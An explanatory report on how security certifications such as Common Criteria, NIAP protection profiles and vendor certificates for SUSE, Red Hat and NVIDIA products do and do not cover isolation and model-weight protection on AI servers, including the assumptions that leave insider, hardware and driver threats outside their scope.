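# Security certification of isolation, access control and weight protection on AI servers

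## AI servers, model weights and the kinds of security certification

In security certification, an independent body checks a product, a running system or an organisation against published requirements and records its finding. Governments use certification to decide which equipment may handle their secrets, and companies use it to reassure customers who cannot inspect the equipment themselves.

An AI host is a server that trains AI models or runs them for users. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model answers. They are usually the most valuable data on the host, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

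RAND (2024), a US research organisation, argued that a thief would target the weights first because they allow someone to run a model without paying to build it. Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing, and RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. A thief who has the weights pays only this running cost and avoids the owner's usage rules and monitoring. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations fit together, but RAND thought the weights themselves might reveal it. Frontier weights already filled terabytes in 2024, which helps defenders a little because a copy that large is hard to move unnoticed.

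### The layers of an AI host

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a current example of such a server. Its accelerators (processors specialised for AI computation) are eight GPUs with about 2.1 terabytes of memory in total. Its general-purpose CPUs are Intel Xeon processors. Two switches connect the GPUs to one another, and eight network ports connect the machine to other servers. Eight internal disks hold about 31 terabytes, enough for many copies of a terabyte-sized model. NVIDIA sells the machine for training models and for running finished ones, which is called inference.

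The top layer of the software is the serving program, such as the open-source vLLM, which takes users' requests and runs the model on them. Operators often package it with its libraries in a container, which the operating system keeps separate from other containers. All containers on one operating system share its kernel, the core program that allocates memory and controls devices, so a flaw in the kernel can expose them all.

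Many operators add a stronger partition underneath, called a virtual machine or guest, which runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. A hypervisor creates the guests and keeps them apart. The *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2026) sets requirements for such software. It is published by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US government's product-certification authority. The profile defines the hypervisor as running at the processor's highest privilege level and mediating all access to CPU and memory. On a server without virtual machines, the host's own kernel does this.

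A kernel operates each disk, network card and GPU through a device driver, which normally runs with the kernel's own privileges. The devices contain their own software, called firmware, which starts before any operating system does. The baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the main board with its own network port, also contains firmware. Administrators use this controller to switch the server on, monitor its temperature or replace its firmware remotely, even when the main operating system is down.

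As a rule, each layer can read and change whatever runs above it, so even a faultless serving program cannot protect against an attacker who controls the hypervisor. A GPU or network card can also bypass this order by reading main memory without going through the CPU, unless the system software has set up the hardware that confines it. Trusted execution environments, protected areas that the hypervisor cannot read, are an attempt to stop lower layers from reading or changing what runs above them.

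### From the disk to the accelerator

The weights reach the GPU through several of these layers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes a design in which the owner encrypts the weights after training and keeps them in ordinary storage. A separate key-management service controls decryption. Commonly, one key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays with the service, encrypts the first. None of this protects copies made before encryption, so a forgotten backup of the training output is enough to expose the weights.

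On an ordinary server, where the weights are decrypted depends on the kind of encryption. With disk encryption, the drive or the kernel decrypts each block as a program reads it, so every program with permission to open the file receives decrypted weights. With file encryption, the kernel handles only encrypted data, and the loading program decrypts it in its own memory.

The weights next move into main memory. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on fast loading, treats Hugging Face's SafeTensors as the de facto standard loader. Files in its format are well suited to mapping, in which the operating system presents the file as if it were already in memory and fetches each piece on first use. The pieces go into the page cache, the kernel's store of recently read file contents, and then to GPU memory, either directly or through temporary staging buffers. *UMLoad* (2026) traces this route on machines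 whose CPU and GPU share one memory, and the route is much the same on a server with separate GPU memory.

Copies of the weights stay in the cache after loading. In *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of how long vLLM takes to start, the researchers had to flush the cache between runs to make the program read from the disk again. In the serving system described in *DeepServe* (2025), the cluster manager fills the cache deliberately by predicting which models will need more capacity and loading them into main memory in advance. A server can therefore hold the weights of a model it is not running.

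A GPU can fetch data only from memory that the kernel has pinned, meaning the kernel will not move it. *MemAscend* (2025) deals with training systems that keep part of their data on disk. In those systems, all data moving between disk and GPU first passes through pinned buffers, which the software reuses for the whole training run. The weights then cross PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its devices, into the GPU's memory.

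A server has to hold model weights unencrypted while it runs the model. Inference consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged methods for computing on encrypted numbers too immature for large models. Encryption can still limit how long, and in how many places, the unencrypted weights exist.

When a model is too large for one accelerator, each process in *DeepServe* loads only its own part of the weights, so a thief would need access to the memory of several accelerators to get them all. *DeepServe* can also broadcast weights from a running accelerator to many new ones, and *FlashBoot* measured a similar GPU-to-GPU path in SGLang, another serving program. A server that receives weights this way may never have stored them on disk, in which case disk encryption doesn't protect them.

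The table marks where the weights are readable on an ordinary host, one without a trusted execution environment.

| Place | Readable? | Who could read them there |
|---|---|---|
| Disk or remote storage | No, as long as the key is elsewhere | Anyone who obtains the key |
| Page cache | Yes with disk encryption, no with file encryption | The kernel, the hypervisor, any program allowed to open the file |
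| Loader's memory and staging buffers | Yes | The loader, the kernel, the hypervisor, devices with access to that memory |
| PCIe link | Yes | The devices at each end, or a probe on the link |
| Accelerator memory | Yes | The serving program, the GPU's driver and firmware, debugging tools |
| Links to other accelerators and servers | Yes, unless the link has its own encryption | The switches and network equipment in between |

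### Four kinds of assessment

No single assessment covers this whole path. An assessor may examine a product, a cryptographic module inside a product, a complete system in operation, or the organisation that runs the system.

| Object | Standards | Example on an AI host | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Common Criteria | A hypervisor | A laboratory found that one version, set up in a stated way, meets its stated security requirements, provided its surroundings behave as the documents assume. |
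| Cryptographic module | FIPS 140-3 | The library that decrypts the weights | The module implements approved algorithms correctly and protects its keys to a stated level. Other software may still fail to use it. |
| Operated system | NIST SP 800-53, FedRAMP | A serving cluster and its administration | Assessors examined the chosen safeguards on the running system, and a responsible official accepted the remaining risk. |
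| Organisation's practices | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 | The way a company grants and withdraws staff access | For ISO/IEC 27001, auditors found a working system for managing information security. For SOC 2, an accounting firm gave a favourable opinion on the company's controls. |

FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian standard. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the FedRAMP programme applies it to cloud services for US federal agencies. A SOC 2 assessment produces an auditor's report, although companies often advertise the report as a certificate.

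These results do not substitute for one another. A cloud company can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate while running a hypervisor that no laboratory has examined, and a company where every engineer knows the administrator's password can run a certified hypervisor. Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating products, has no criteria for staffing, premises or procedures beyond those tied directly to the product's security functions. It treats a product's evaluation as one input to a later decision on whether to authorise the whole system to operate.

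### Who does what in a product certification

Under Common Criteria, the developer starts the process. It supplies the product, the instructions for setting it up securely, the design documents, and a security target, which defines what the evaluation will cover. It usually also hires and pays the laboratory.

The laboratory examines the documents, tests the product and looks for exploitable weaknesses. It sends its verdict and reasons to the certification body in an evaluation technical report. The certification body supervises the laboratory, checks the report, and issues the certificate and a public certification report. This supervision matters because the laboratory is judging its own customer's product.

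Buyers then have to work out whether the certified product fits their needs, which they cannot do from the certificate alone. CSE's *Certified products*, the list kept by Canada's certification authority, therefore requires a security target alongside each certificate, detailing which properties the laboratory evaluated. Some buyers have a narrower choice. Products that pass in the United States go onto a list from which the Defense Department and other users of national security systems may buy (NIAP, 2023).

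Countries that have signed the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates, which government bodies have traditionally issued or supervised. According to *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a procedure from Sweden's certification body, CSEC, the national bodies of EU members could issue no new certificates after 27 February 2026, and private certification bodies take over under a common EU scheme. The private bodies and the laboratories must be accredited, which means passing an outside check of their competence. A private body's certificate carries the international mark only if a government authority has licensed the body and approved that certificate.

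### The vocabulary of Common Criteria

Suppose a company wants a certificate for a file server it sells, a program that stores documents for several departments. The company must first define exactly what the laboratory will examine, such as version 4.2 of the program with anonymous access switched off. This is the target of evaluation, or TOE. Common Criteria allows a TOE to be a whole product, part of one or a combination of several, as long as nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

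The security target (ST) then describes the problem that the TOE has to solve. The assets are the stored files. The standard defines a threat as an adverse action that an agent performs on an asset, so one threat here is that an employee in sales reads the legal department's files. The ST may also include the owner's policies, for instance that only administrators with a certain clearance may manage the server. It also lists assumptions, such as that those administrators are honest and that the server room has a lock. The laboratory accepts these assumptions without testing them.

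The developer uses the problem to derive security functional requirements (SFRs), the requirements for what the TOE must do. In plain words, one might require the server to open a file only for users whose department is on the file's access list. Real SFRs follow templates from a catalogue in the standard so that buyers can compare products, and their names are codes. For example, FDP_VMS_EXT in NIAP's virtualization profile covers the separation of virtual machines. FDP stands for the class of requirements on protecting user data, VMS stands for VM separation, and EXT marks an extended requirement, which the profile's writers added because nothing in the catalogue fit.

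The other half is assurance, the grounds for believing that the file server meets its SFRs. The laboratory might read the design, log in as a salesperson and try to open legal files, and then look for ways around the access check. Two file servers can have identical SFRs but very different assurance if one developer paid for a few days of testing and the other for a review of the source code. The standard offers ready-made packages of such work, called evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7.

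A government that buys many file servers can set out its security requirements for all of them in one document, called a protection profile (PP), which doesn't name a product. Each developer then writes a security target (ST) that conforms to the PP, and the buyer can compare the results. NIAP's virtualization profile is a PP for hypervisors and the software around them. It uses the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, although ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) replaced the first part of that edition in May 2026, mostly with revised terminology and corrections.

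Everything outside the TOE is its operational environment. For the file server, that includes the operating system, the disks, the network and the people with keys to the room. If the company relies on the operating system to encrypt stored files, that encryption is part of the environment, and the laboratory that certifies the file server does not evaluate it.

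## What the certified product includes and leaves out

Red Hat and SUSE sell competing versions of Linux for servers. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 received a US Common Criteria certificate in February 2025, and SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP4 received a German one in February 2026. Both use version 5.14 of the Linux kernel, and both can run containers and virtual machines. But the certificates cover different parts of the two systems, and an operator who wants to use either one on an AI host has to read its security target to find out which parts.

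### Two Linux systems with different boundaries

*Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 Security Target* (Nickel, 2025) defines the target of evaluation (TOE) as software alone, a single build of the operating system labeled cc-config-9.4-1. The security functions claimed for this build are the basic ones for a multi-user server. It checks file and directory permissions, authenticates users by password or cryptographic key, encrypts remote administration and logs security events. It also verifies updates before installing them and the kernel before starting it.

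The evaluation does not cover the product's SELinux, virtualization, container or Gnome desktop functions. SELinux is a part of the kernel that enforces an administrator's rules on what each program may access, even where ordinary file permissions would allow more. It is also a standard way on Red Hat systems to prevent one virtual machine or container from accessing another's files. A customer who puts two models on one Red Hat server and separates them with containers or virtual machines therefore depends on functions that the laboratory did not evaluate.

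Nickel gives no reason for the exclusions, but the choice of protection profile probably explains most of them. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)'s *Validation Report for the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4* (2025) limits the evaluation to the requirements in one profile for general-purpose operating systems and two add-on packages for encrypted connections. NIAP keeps its requirements for virtual machines in a separate profile. Its validators draw no conclusion about whether functions outside the evaluation work, and anyone who needs those functions has to have them assessed separately.

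The intended uses in Nickel's document include cloud services on "physical or virtual hardware". This wording allows Red Hat Linux to run as a guest on another company's hypervisor, but it doesn't make Red Hat's own hypervisor part of the certificate.

SUSE (2026) used a 2010 German profile for operating systems and added the profile's optional virtualization package, so virtual machines are inside the boundary. They run on KVM, a component that turns the Linux kernel into a hypervisor. The kernel treats each guest as an ordinary process, which also contains QEMU, the program that imitates the guest's hardware.

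The SUSE system uses AppArmor, an alternative to SELinux, to keep guests apart. Each guest gets a unique label, which its disks and devices share. The kernel refuses access when the labels differ. If an attacker breaks out of a guest into its QEMU process, the label should still block access to the disk that holds another guest's weights.

The certified SUSE system has SELinux and two ways of encrypting individual files disabled, which leaves encryption of whole disks or partitions as the evaluated way to protect stored data. SUSE attributes these exclusions to limited resources during the evaluation and notes that an excluded function is not necessarily insecure.

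SUSE permits containers but makes no security claim for them. The laboratory checked that containers, used as the configuration guide prescribes, do not weaken the functions that SUSE does claim. An operator may therefore run containers on a certified SUSE host, but the certification does not establish that one container cannot read another's data.

Like Red Hat, SUSE leaves the hardware and its firmware out of the certified product. The laboratory still tested some hardware functions that the software depends on, including memory separation and the IOMMU, the unit that confines devices to their own part of main memory. The results are evidence about the particular machines it tested. A processor flaw would not contradict the certificate, because SUSE only assumes that the processor works.

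### The evaluated configuration

In Common Criteria documents, the "evaluated configuration" is the setup that the laboratory examined. BSI, the German federal office that certified the SUSE system, specifies this configuration down to individual files (BSI, 2026). The customer starts from one of three installation images, which BSI identifies by checksum, and then has to install twelve updated components at exact versions. The kernel must be version 5.14.21-150400.24.184.1. The certificate does not cover a later kernel, even one that fixes a newly discovered flaw, until SUSE applies for an extension and BSI grants it.

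The evaluated configuration also specifies the processors. BSI lists four families: Intel's Cascade Lake, AMD's Zen 3, ARM processors of the ARMv8.2-A design, and IBM's z15 mainframe. Nickel's list for Red Hat also includes Cascade Lake, in a Dell PowerEdge R440 server, alongside IBM's z16 and Power10. Intel introduced Cascade Lake in 2019, and the Xeon processors in NVIDIA's DGX B300 are several generations newer. Installing either Linux distribution on a DGX B300 therefore departs from the evaluated configuration, even without a GPU driver.

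The settings come from a document called the *Evaluated Configuration Guide*, and SUSE permits no deviation from it. Several of the fixed points would be awkward in an AI data centre:

- Users log in with passwords or SSH keys. Smart cards are not part of the configuration.
- Anyone who uses the system console must connect it directly to the server and give it the same physical protection. It is hard to see how an administrator could open the console over the network, through the baseboard management controller, and still comply.
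- The TOE is a single machine, and clusters are not allowed. Several certified servers may share a network if each enforces its own policy. SUSE does not define a cluster, but a model that runs across several servers under one manager looks a lot like one.
- Administrators cannot load or unload device drivers as kernel modules, which are pieces of code added to the kernel, while the system is running. All drivers have to go in at startup.

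In its account of the developer's tests, BSI reports that SUSE had no direct tests for some of the kernel's internal interfaces, including the ones that load drivers. BSI accepted this because the certified system uses those interfaces only at startup, so every normal start exercises them. This argument doesn't apply to a server that loads drivers later.

The documents are not always consistent. In its security target, SUSE gives the encrypted file system eCryptFS as an example of a function that customers may use, then forbids it in the table that follows. An operator has to use the configuration guide to resolve such conflicts, because BSI makes the certificate conditional on following the guide.

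Breaking one of these rules on a server means that the certificate no longer describes that server, though it remains valid for SUSE's product. Nobody has to notify BSI, so an operator can go on citing the certificate for years afterward.

### NIAP's boundary rule for hypervisors

Red Hat and SUSE each decided what to put inside the boundary, within the limits of their profiles. For hypervisors, NIAP makes part of that decision for the vendor. Version 2.0 of its virtualization profile, dated 21 May 2026, includes the hypervisor and its management tools. It excludes the hardware, the firmware, any host operating system, all software that runs in a guest, and general-purpose drivers for physical devices, even those the hypervisor needs to work.

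What the certified product includes depends on how the vendor delivers the hypervisor. If the hypervisor installs directly on the hardware, the target of evaluation (TOE) generally includes everything the customer installs. If it is added to an ordinary operating system, the TOE includes only the components added for virtualization. NIAP warns that a successful evaluation implies nothing about the host operating system, however closely the hypervisor is integrated with it.

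KVM doesn't fit this rule well. As BSI describes it, KVM makes the entire Linux kernel the hypervisor, so a flaw in a part of the kernel unrelated to virtualization can still give an attacker control of every guest. Under NIAP's rule, most of that kernel would seem to count as host operating system and fall outside the certified product, but SUSE's certificate under the German profile includes the whole kernel. BSI (2026) issued a second certificate for the same SUSE release against version 1.1 of NIAP's profile. A customer who hears only that SUSE Linux is certified therefore can't tell which requirements the laboratory applied, or to how much of the kernel.

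NIAP lists physical device drivers among the usual components of the software that runs virtual machines, but its boundary rule excludes general-purpose drivers. If a vendor ships a bare-metal hypervisor with a built-in GPU driver, the driver could arguably fall inside or outside the TOE, and the vendor has to settle the question in the security target. Some hypervisors confine each driver to its own virtual machine, which NIAP calls a service VM. The service VM is part of the TOE, but a general-purpose driver running in it is not.

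NIAP gives the example of a virtual machine that encrypts data. If the hypervisor needs this encryption to keep guests apart, the virtual machine is part of the TOE. If the encryption only protects the guests' own data, NIAP treats the virtual machine like any other guest. By that test, a virtual machine that decrypts model weights for a serving program would be outside the TOE.

The laboratory runs the same tests whether the hypervisor or the platform beneath it provides a function. A product can therefore pass with help from hardware or a host operating system that nobody evaluated. This is partly why the vendor must repeat the tests on every platform it wants to claim, unless it can show that platforms are equivalent. A pass is some evidence for the combination tested, but much weaker evidence for the same hypervisor on another server.

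NIAP's profile does not address containers, so a vendor cannot use it to certify that two containers on one kernel are isolated from each other.

### What NVIDIA's certificate for cars covers

NVIDIA also has a certified hypervisor, DRIVE OS Virtualization Software 6.0.9.3.1. NVIDIA designed it for cars, where it runs on Orin, a chip that combines ARM processor cores with a GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). On 19 February 2026, the hypervisor received a Dutch certificate at EAL4, the same level as SUSE's, with an additional requirement on correcting flaws.

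The certified product consists of four files, which contain the hypervisor's kernel, an extension of the kernel that runs alongside each guest, a manager for starting and stopping the system, and a table of settings. It excludes the chip, the firmware that verifies and starts the hypervisor, and the software that runs in the processor's separate secure mode. NVIDIA assumes that attackers cannot use the firmware or the secure-mode software to attack the hypervisor.

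The memory policy is the most interesting part for AI hosts. The hypervisor assigns each page of memory to an owner, and a guest can reach a page only if the hypervisor has mapped it into that guest's address space. Different hardware units enforce this for the processor cores, for devices that read memory directly, and for the GPU, so a guest should not be able to use the GPU to read another guest's private memory. Whoever builds the system into a car assigns devices to guests in advance, and nobody can change the assignments while the system is running.

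DRIVE OS is a useful precedent because a laboratory evaluated a hypervisor whose security policy explicitly covers a GPU. But the policy protects the main memory that guests use. In a data-centre server, the weights are in the GPU's own memory most of the time, and the policy has no rules for that memory. The certificate also doesn't cover a data-centre GPU's firmware or the switches that connect eight such GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't claim conformance to a protection profile, so a buyer can't check the product against a common list of requirements for hypervisors.

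Brown (2026), in *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, reports that evaluators spent three weeks on penetration testing under emulator conditions, tested only the software's logic, and found no exploitable weakness. The report's paragraph on scope states that the product's own functions counter every threat the evaluation identified, but this is followed by a leftover template instruction to keep that sentence only if the environment has no part in countering threats. NVIDIA's security target relies on the environment to help counter all four of its threats, and it is the better guide to the product's boundary.

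### Adding a GPU driver and a container runtime

None of the certified configurations is a working AI host. An operator who starts from the SUSE system has to add a GPU driver and usually a container runtime, the program that creates and starts containers. How these additions affect the certificate depends on where they are installed.

If the operator installs the GPU driver on the host, the driver has the same privileges as the code that enforces the AppArmor labels, so a flaw in it could expose every guest. Neither SUSE's security target nor BSI's report mentions GPU drivers, so whether the certificate still applies depends on their general conditions. Loading the driver at startup would comply with the rule on kernel modules, although each driver update would then require a restart. But BSI certified one version of the system in one configuration, and the driver changes that system by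 adding a large piece of unexamined code to the kernel. SUSE's claims about separation may still be true on such a server, but the certificate is no longer evidence for them.

The alternative is to give the GPU to a guest, an arrangement called passthrough. SUSE lists any PCI device on the host, which includes a GPU, among the resources a guest can have. According to NVIDIA's release notes for its data-centre driver, passthrough needs a processor with virtualization support and a platform that can remap devices' access to memory, which the IOMMU does. The SUSE evaluation covered both functions on the listed machines.

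With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest's kernel. SUSE classes all code in a guest as user data, which the system protects but does not rely on, so the guest can load any driver without changing the host's configuration. SUSE's claim that guests cannot reach one another's resources still applies and now covers the GPU. An attacker who exploits the driver gets control of that guest and its weights, but should not reach other guests. That isolation depends on the IOMMU and the GPU's firmware, and SUSE's list of tested machines does not include a GPU.

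The container runtime raises the same choice. A container that uses a GPU on the host needs the driver in the host's kernel, which brings back the first problem. The runtime itself is also a problem. SUSE's provisions for containers mention libvirt, which also manages its virtual machines, and allow it to run as root, the administrator account with full privileges. They do not mention Docker or containerd, which operators commonly use for serving programs. Both usually run as root, but SUSE expects unevaluated applications on a certified host to run without root privileges. An operator who wants Docker on the host would have to find permission for it in the configuration guide.

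Even where containers are allowed, the certification covers little of what separates them. SUSE claims that the kernel enforces file permissions between user accounts. If two containers run under different accounts, and only one account may read a weight file, the other container should be unable to open it. However, a container that runs as root on the host can override those permissions. SUSE makes no claim about anything else that is supposed to keep containers apart.

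The operator can keep most of the SUSE certificate's coverage by putting the driver, the runtime and the serving program in one guest and passing the GPUs through to it. Models that must stay separate then need different guests, because the certificate does not cover separation between containers in the same guest. This approach is not covered by Red Hat's certificate, which excludes virtual machines. Running Red Hat Linux as the guest does not help much either, because the driver is then loaded into Red Hat's own kernel.

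The table shows how the three certificates and NIAP's profile treat each layer of an AI host. "Inside" means the evaluation covers a security claim about the layer. "Outside" means the documents exclude the layer or make it part of the environment. "Unaddressed" means they do not deal with it.

| Layer | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 | SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP4 | NVIDIA DRIVE OS 6.0.9.3.1 | NIAP virtualization profile 2.0 |
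|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | Unaddressed | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Containers | Outside | Outside, but allowed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| Separation of virtual machines | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Host kernel | Inside | Inside | Inside (NVIDIA's own small kernel) | Outside if it belongs to a general-purpose operating system |
| GPU driver on the host | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Outside |
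| Server hardware and firmware | Outside | Outside, with some functions tested | Outside (the Orin chip) | Outside |
| Data-centre GPU and its firmware | Outside | Outside | Unaddressed | Outside |

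## The threats and the environment a certificate assumes

The Red Hat, SUSE and NVIDIA certificates all exclude the hardware and its firmware from the certified product. A hypervisor can keep two guests apart only if the processor carries out its instructions correctly, so the vendor has to state how the excluded parts must behave. These statements first appear in the security problem definition, the part of a protection profile or security target that lists threats, organisational security policies and assumptions.

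### The security problem definition

Under Common Criteria (2022), a profile can describe the agent behind a threat by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. In one of the standard's examples, which is close to weight theft, a skilled hacker with ordinary equipment copies confidential files from a company's network for pay.

Lawmakers and owners can both set organisational security policies, which need not address a particular attacker. A government might require all its products to follow a national encryption standard, and an AI company might require two people to approve every export of weights. NIAP's virtualization profile and Nickel's security target for Red Hat contain no such policies, so neither has one that would require a vendor to support the AI company's two-person rule.

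A vendor may make assumptions only about the product's environment. It cannot assume that the product itself works, because the evaluation is meant to test that. The laboratory does not test assumptions, but it may object to an unrealistic one when it reviews the security target. It judges whether an assumption is realistic for the general type of product and environment, and never sees a particular customer's data centre.

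Common Criteria calls the security problem definition "axiomatic", meaning that the standard does not cover how the author arrived at it. It also warns that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of this definition. Nickel copied the threats and assumptions for Red Hat from NIAP's operating-system profile. NIAP wrote that profile for general-purpose systems, so the list is the same whether a customer's server holds a frontier model or a payroll database.

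### How the argument works

The standard divides the solution between the product and its environment, and each gets its own security objectives. It gives several reasons for leaving the environment unevaluated. Its methods suit products and the places where developers make them, checking every safeguard could cost too much, and another evaluation may already have covered some of them. The resulting argument has three parts:

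- F: the product meets all its security functional requirements.
- E: the environment meets all its security objectives.
- T: the product and the environment together counter every listed threat.

If F and E are both true, then T is true, but T covers only the threats on the list. The laboratory collects evidence for F, but not for E, and reviews the reasoning that leads from F and E to T. If E is false on a particular server, the certificate is no longer a reason to believe T, though T may still be true because the product might resist the attack anyway.

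"Counter" also has a broad meaning in the standard, which includes making an attack less likely and limiting the damage, for instance with backups or insurance. Backups help when an attacker destroys data, but they don't help once a thief has copied the weights.

Older profiles have a step between threats and requirements, an objective written in ordinary language. In the standard's example, the threat is that someone reads confidential information travelling between two points, and the objective is that the product will keep this information confidential. The profile's author then translates the objective into functional requirements. The operating-system profile behind Red Hat's certificate includes this step.

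NIAP wrote version 2.0 of its virtualization profile in a newer form called direct rationale, which omits objectives for the product and links each threat directly to the functional requirements meant to counter it. This makes it easier to trace a threat to something a laboratory can test, but readers no longer get a plain statement of what the product should achieve.

The newer form still includes objectives for the environment. NIAP's table links each assumption to one or more of these objectives, but not to the threats that would return if the assumption were false. A customer who discovers that the server room was unlocked for a month therefore has to work out which threats have returned without help from the table.

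### What the operating-system profile assumes

The operating-system profile lists four threats. Two are attackers on the network, who may tamper with traffic or listen to it. The third is a compromised application that attacks the operating system it runs on, and the fourth is an attacker who has physical access to the machine for a limited time.

The main assumption about the machine is A.PLATFORM, that the operating system runs on "a trustworthy computing platform". (The prefix A marks an assumption, and T marks a threat.) On an AI host, the platform includes the CPUs and their firmware, the baseboard management controller, the GPUs and the network cards, plus the hypervisor if the operating system runs as a guest. The matching objective only requires the customer to install the system on trusted hardware, and Nickel gives no test for which hardware to trust.

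The assumption A.PROPER_ADMIN is that the administrator is not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile, and follows the organisation's security policy. An administrator with root privileges can read every unencrypted weight file on the server, so the profile offers little protection against one who wants to steal them. The assumption also fails if an administrator carelessly copies the weights to a shared disk to save time.

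A similar assumption covers ordinary users, but not malicious software acting in a user's name, which the product still has to confine. The environment's objectives also include advice that a company can check, such as giving standard accounts only the privileges they need and giving people with more access a separate account for it.

The profile partly covers physical attack, since its threats include an attacker with limited time at the machine. However, its objective for protected storage calls for encryption only for credentials, such as passwords and keys, in case someone takes the disk. For other files, it calls for access controls against other users of the same system. Those controls stop working once a thief connects the disk to another computer, so the objective leaves weights on a stolen disk readable unless the owner has encrypted them.

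### What the virtualization profile assumes

NIAP's virtualization profile lists twelve threats. Several would concern a company running two customers' models on one server: data could leak between virtual machines, or a guest could take over the hypervisor or interfere with the underlying machine. The profile's assumptions cover the building, the platform, the administrators and the users.

**A.PHYSICAL** is the assumption that the environment provides physical security "commensurate with the value" of the product and its data. NIAP does not specify which guards, locks or cameras a given value requires, so each owner has to decide what is enough. A locked cupboard might satisfy the assumption for a small firm's mail server, but weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce need much stronger protection.

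**A.PLATFORM_INTEGRITY** is the assumption that nobody has compromised the platform before the customer installs the hypervisor. The only objective NIAP gives to support it is physical security, and the explanation more or less repeats the assumption. Guards at the data centre can't reverse firmware changes made at the factory or in transit. Measured launch, in which the server records cryptographic fingerprints of its platform and hypervisor as it starts, would help to reveal altered firmware. NIAP defines a requirement for it but doesn't make it mandatory.

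**A.TRUSTED_ADMIN** is the assumption that administrators follow all the guidance they receive. NIAP explains that organisations train and vet people before giving them the job. But under NIAP's definition, an administrator can be, and often is, software. On an AI cluster, the program that creates and moves virtual machines would probably count. Training and vetting people doesn't secure that program, so the company has to do so by other means.

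NIAP is also inconsistent about hostile administrators. Its threats include a malicious administrator who misconfigures the system (T.MISCONFIGURATION) or makes it run altered code (T.UNAUTHORIZED_MODIFICATION), but its assumption about administrators rules out malicious ones. One way to reconcile the two is to read the requirements as making abuse harder to commit or easier to notice, without preventing it. For instance, the hypervisor must log administrators' actions and send the logs to another machine. But NIAP does not require a separate auditor role, so a malicious administrator may also manage the logs of their own actions.

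Suppose that an administrator takes a bribe to steal a model's weights. The management functions in NIAP's profile include checkpointing a virtual machine, which means saving its state so that it can resume later. A checkpoint normally contains the guest's main memory, including any weights in its page cache, so the administrator can steal those weights by making a checkpoint and taking it away. The theft doesn't contradict the certificate, because the hypervisor met every requirement and the certificate's assumption that administrators can be trusted was false.

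A profile's author decides how far to trust administrators. Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2024) notes that this trust varies between profiles and security targets. The standard gives an administrator who violates users' privacy as an example of a threat. NIAP could therefore write a profile for AI hosts that counts administrators among the attackers, though vendors would then need a way to keep weights from the people who run the machines.

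NIAP assumes that users are not hostile, but a company that rents virtual machines to strangers can't know this about its customers. As in the operating-system profile, the requirements must still confine malicious applications that act as the user, so the assumption is probably less harmful than it sounds.

### Device drivers as a threat

NIAP's threat T.3P_SOFTWARE is malicious or badly written third-party software or firmware that supports the product. NIAP lists device drivers as the first example, although the boundary rule excludes general-purpose drivers from the evaluation. This is reasonable in principle, because a hypervisor can protect against an unevaluated driver by confining it to a service VM.

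The profile's requirement for isolating device drivers is not mandatory either, so a hypervisor can conform while a driver runs beside it with full privileges. A GPU driver in the kernel of a KVM host runs this way. Hardware that confines the GPU does not confine the driver, because the kernel controls that hardware.

Safety then depends on the driver being sound. The laboratory did not examine the driver, and NIAP doesn't list a sound driver among its assumptions. The closest assumption, A.PLATFORM_INTEGRITY, is only that the platform was not compromised before installation. A driver that had a programming error from the start would satisfy this assumption and could still let an attacker take the weights.

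### The attackers in RAND's study

Neither profile specifies how skilled or well funded its attackers are. Common Criteria rates attack potential separately, and the rating determines how hard the laboratory must try to break the product. For model weights, the usual reference is RAND's 2024 study, which introduced five levels of attacker capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

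RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and 6 from national security agencies. They compiled 38 attack vectors, methods that bring an attacker closer to stealing weights. They generally included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported non-public cases.

The capacities describe single operations in terms of their people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how companies can protect their research methods, kept the same definitions.

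| Capacity | Operation | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's support, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
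| OC5 | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A system at a given level should be able to stop most operations of the matching capacity. For SL5, RAND said only that one could plausibly claim this of the system. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and a later draft standard is an attempt to define it in detail.

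The levels rest on expert judgment, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### How many of these attacks the profiles assume away

RAND sorted the 38 vectors into nine categories, including unauthorised physical access (seven vectors), human intelligence such as bribery and extortion (five), and supply chain attacks (three). Counting deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, which RAND lists in a different category, 16 of the 38 vectors, or about 42 percent, depend mainly on people, premises or suppliers.

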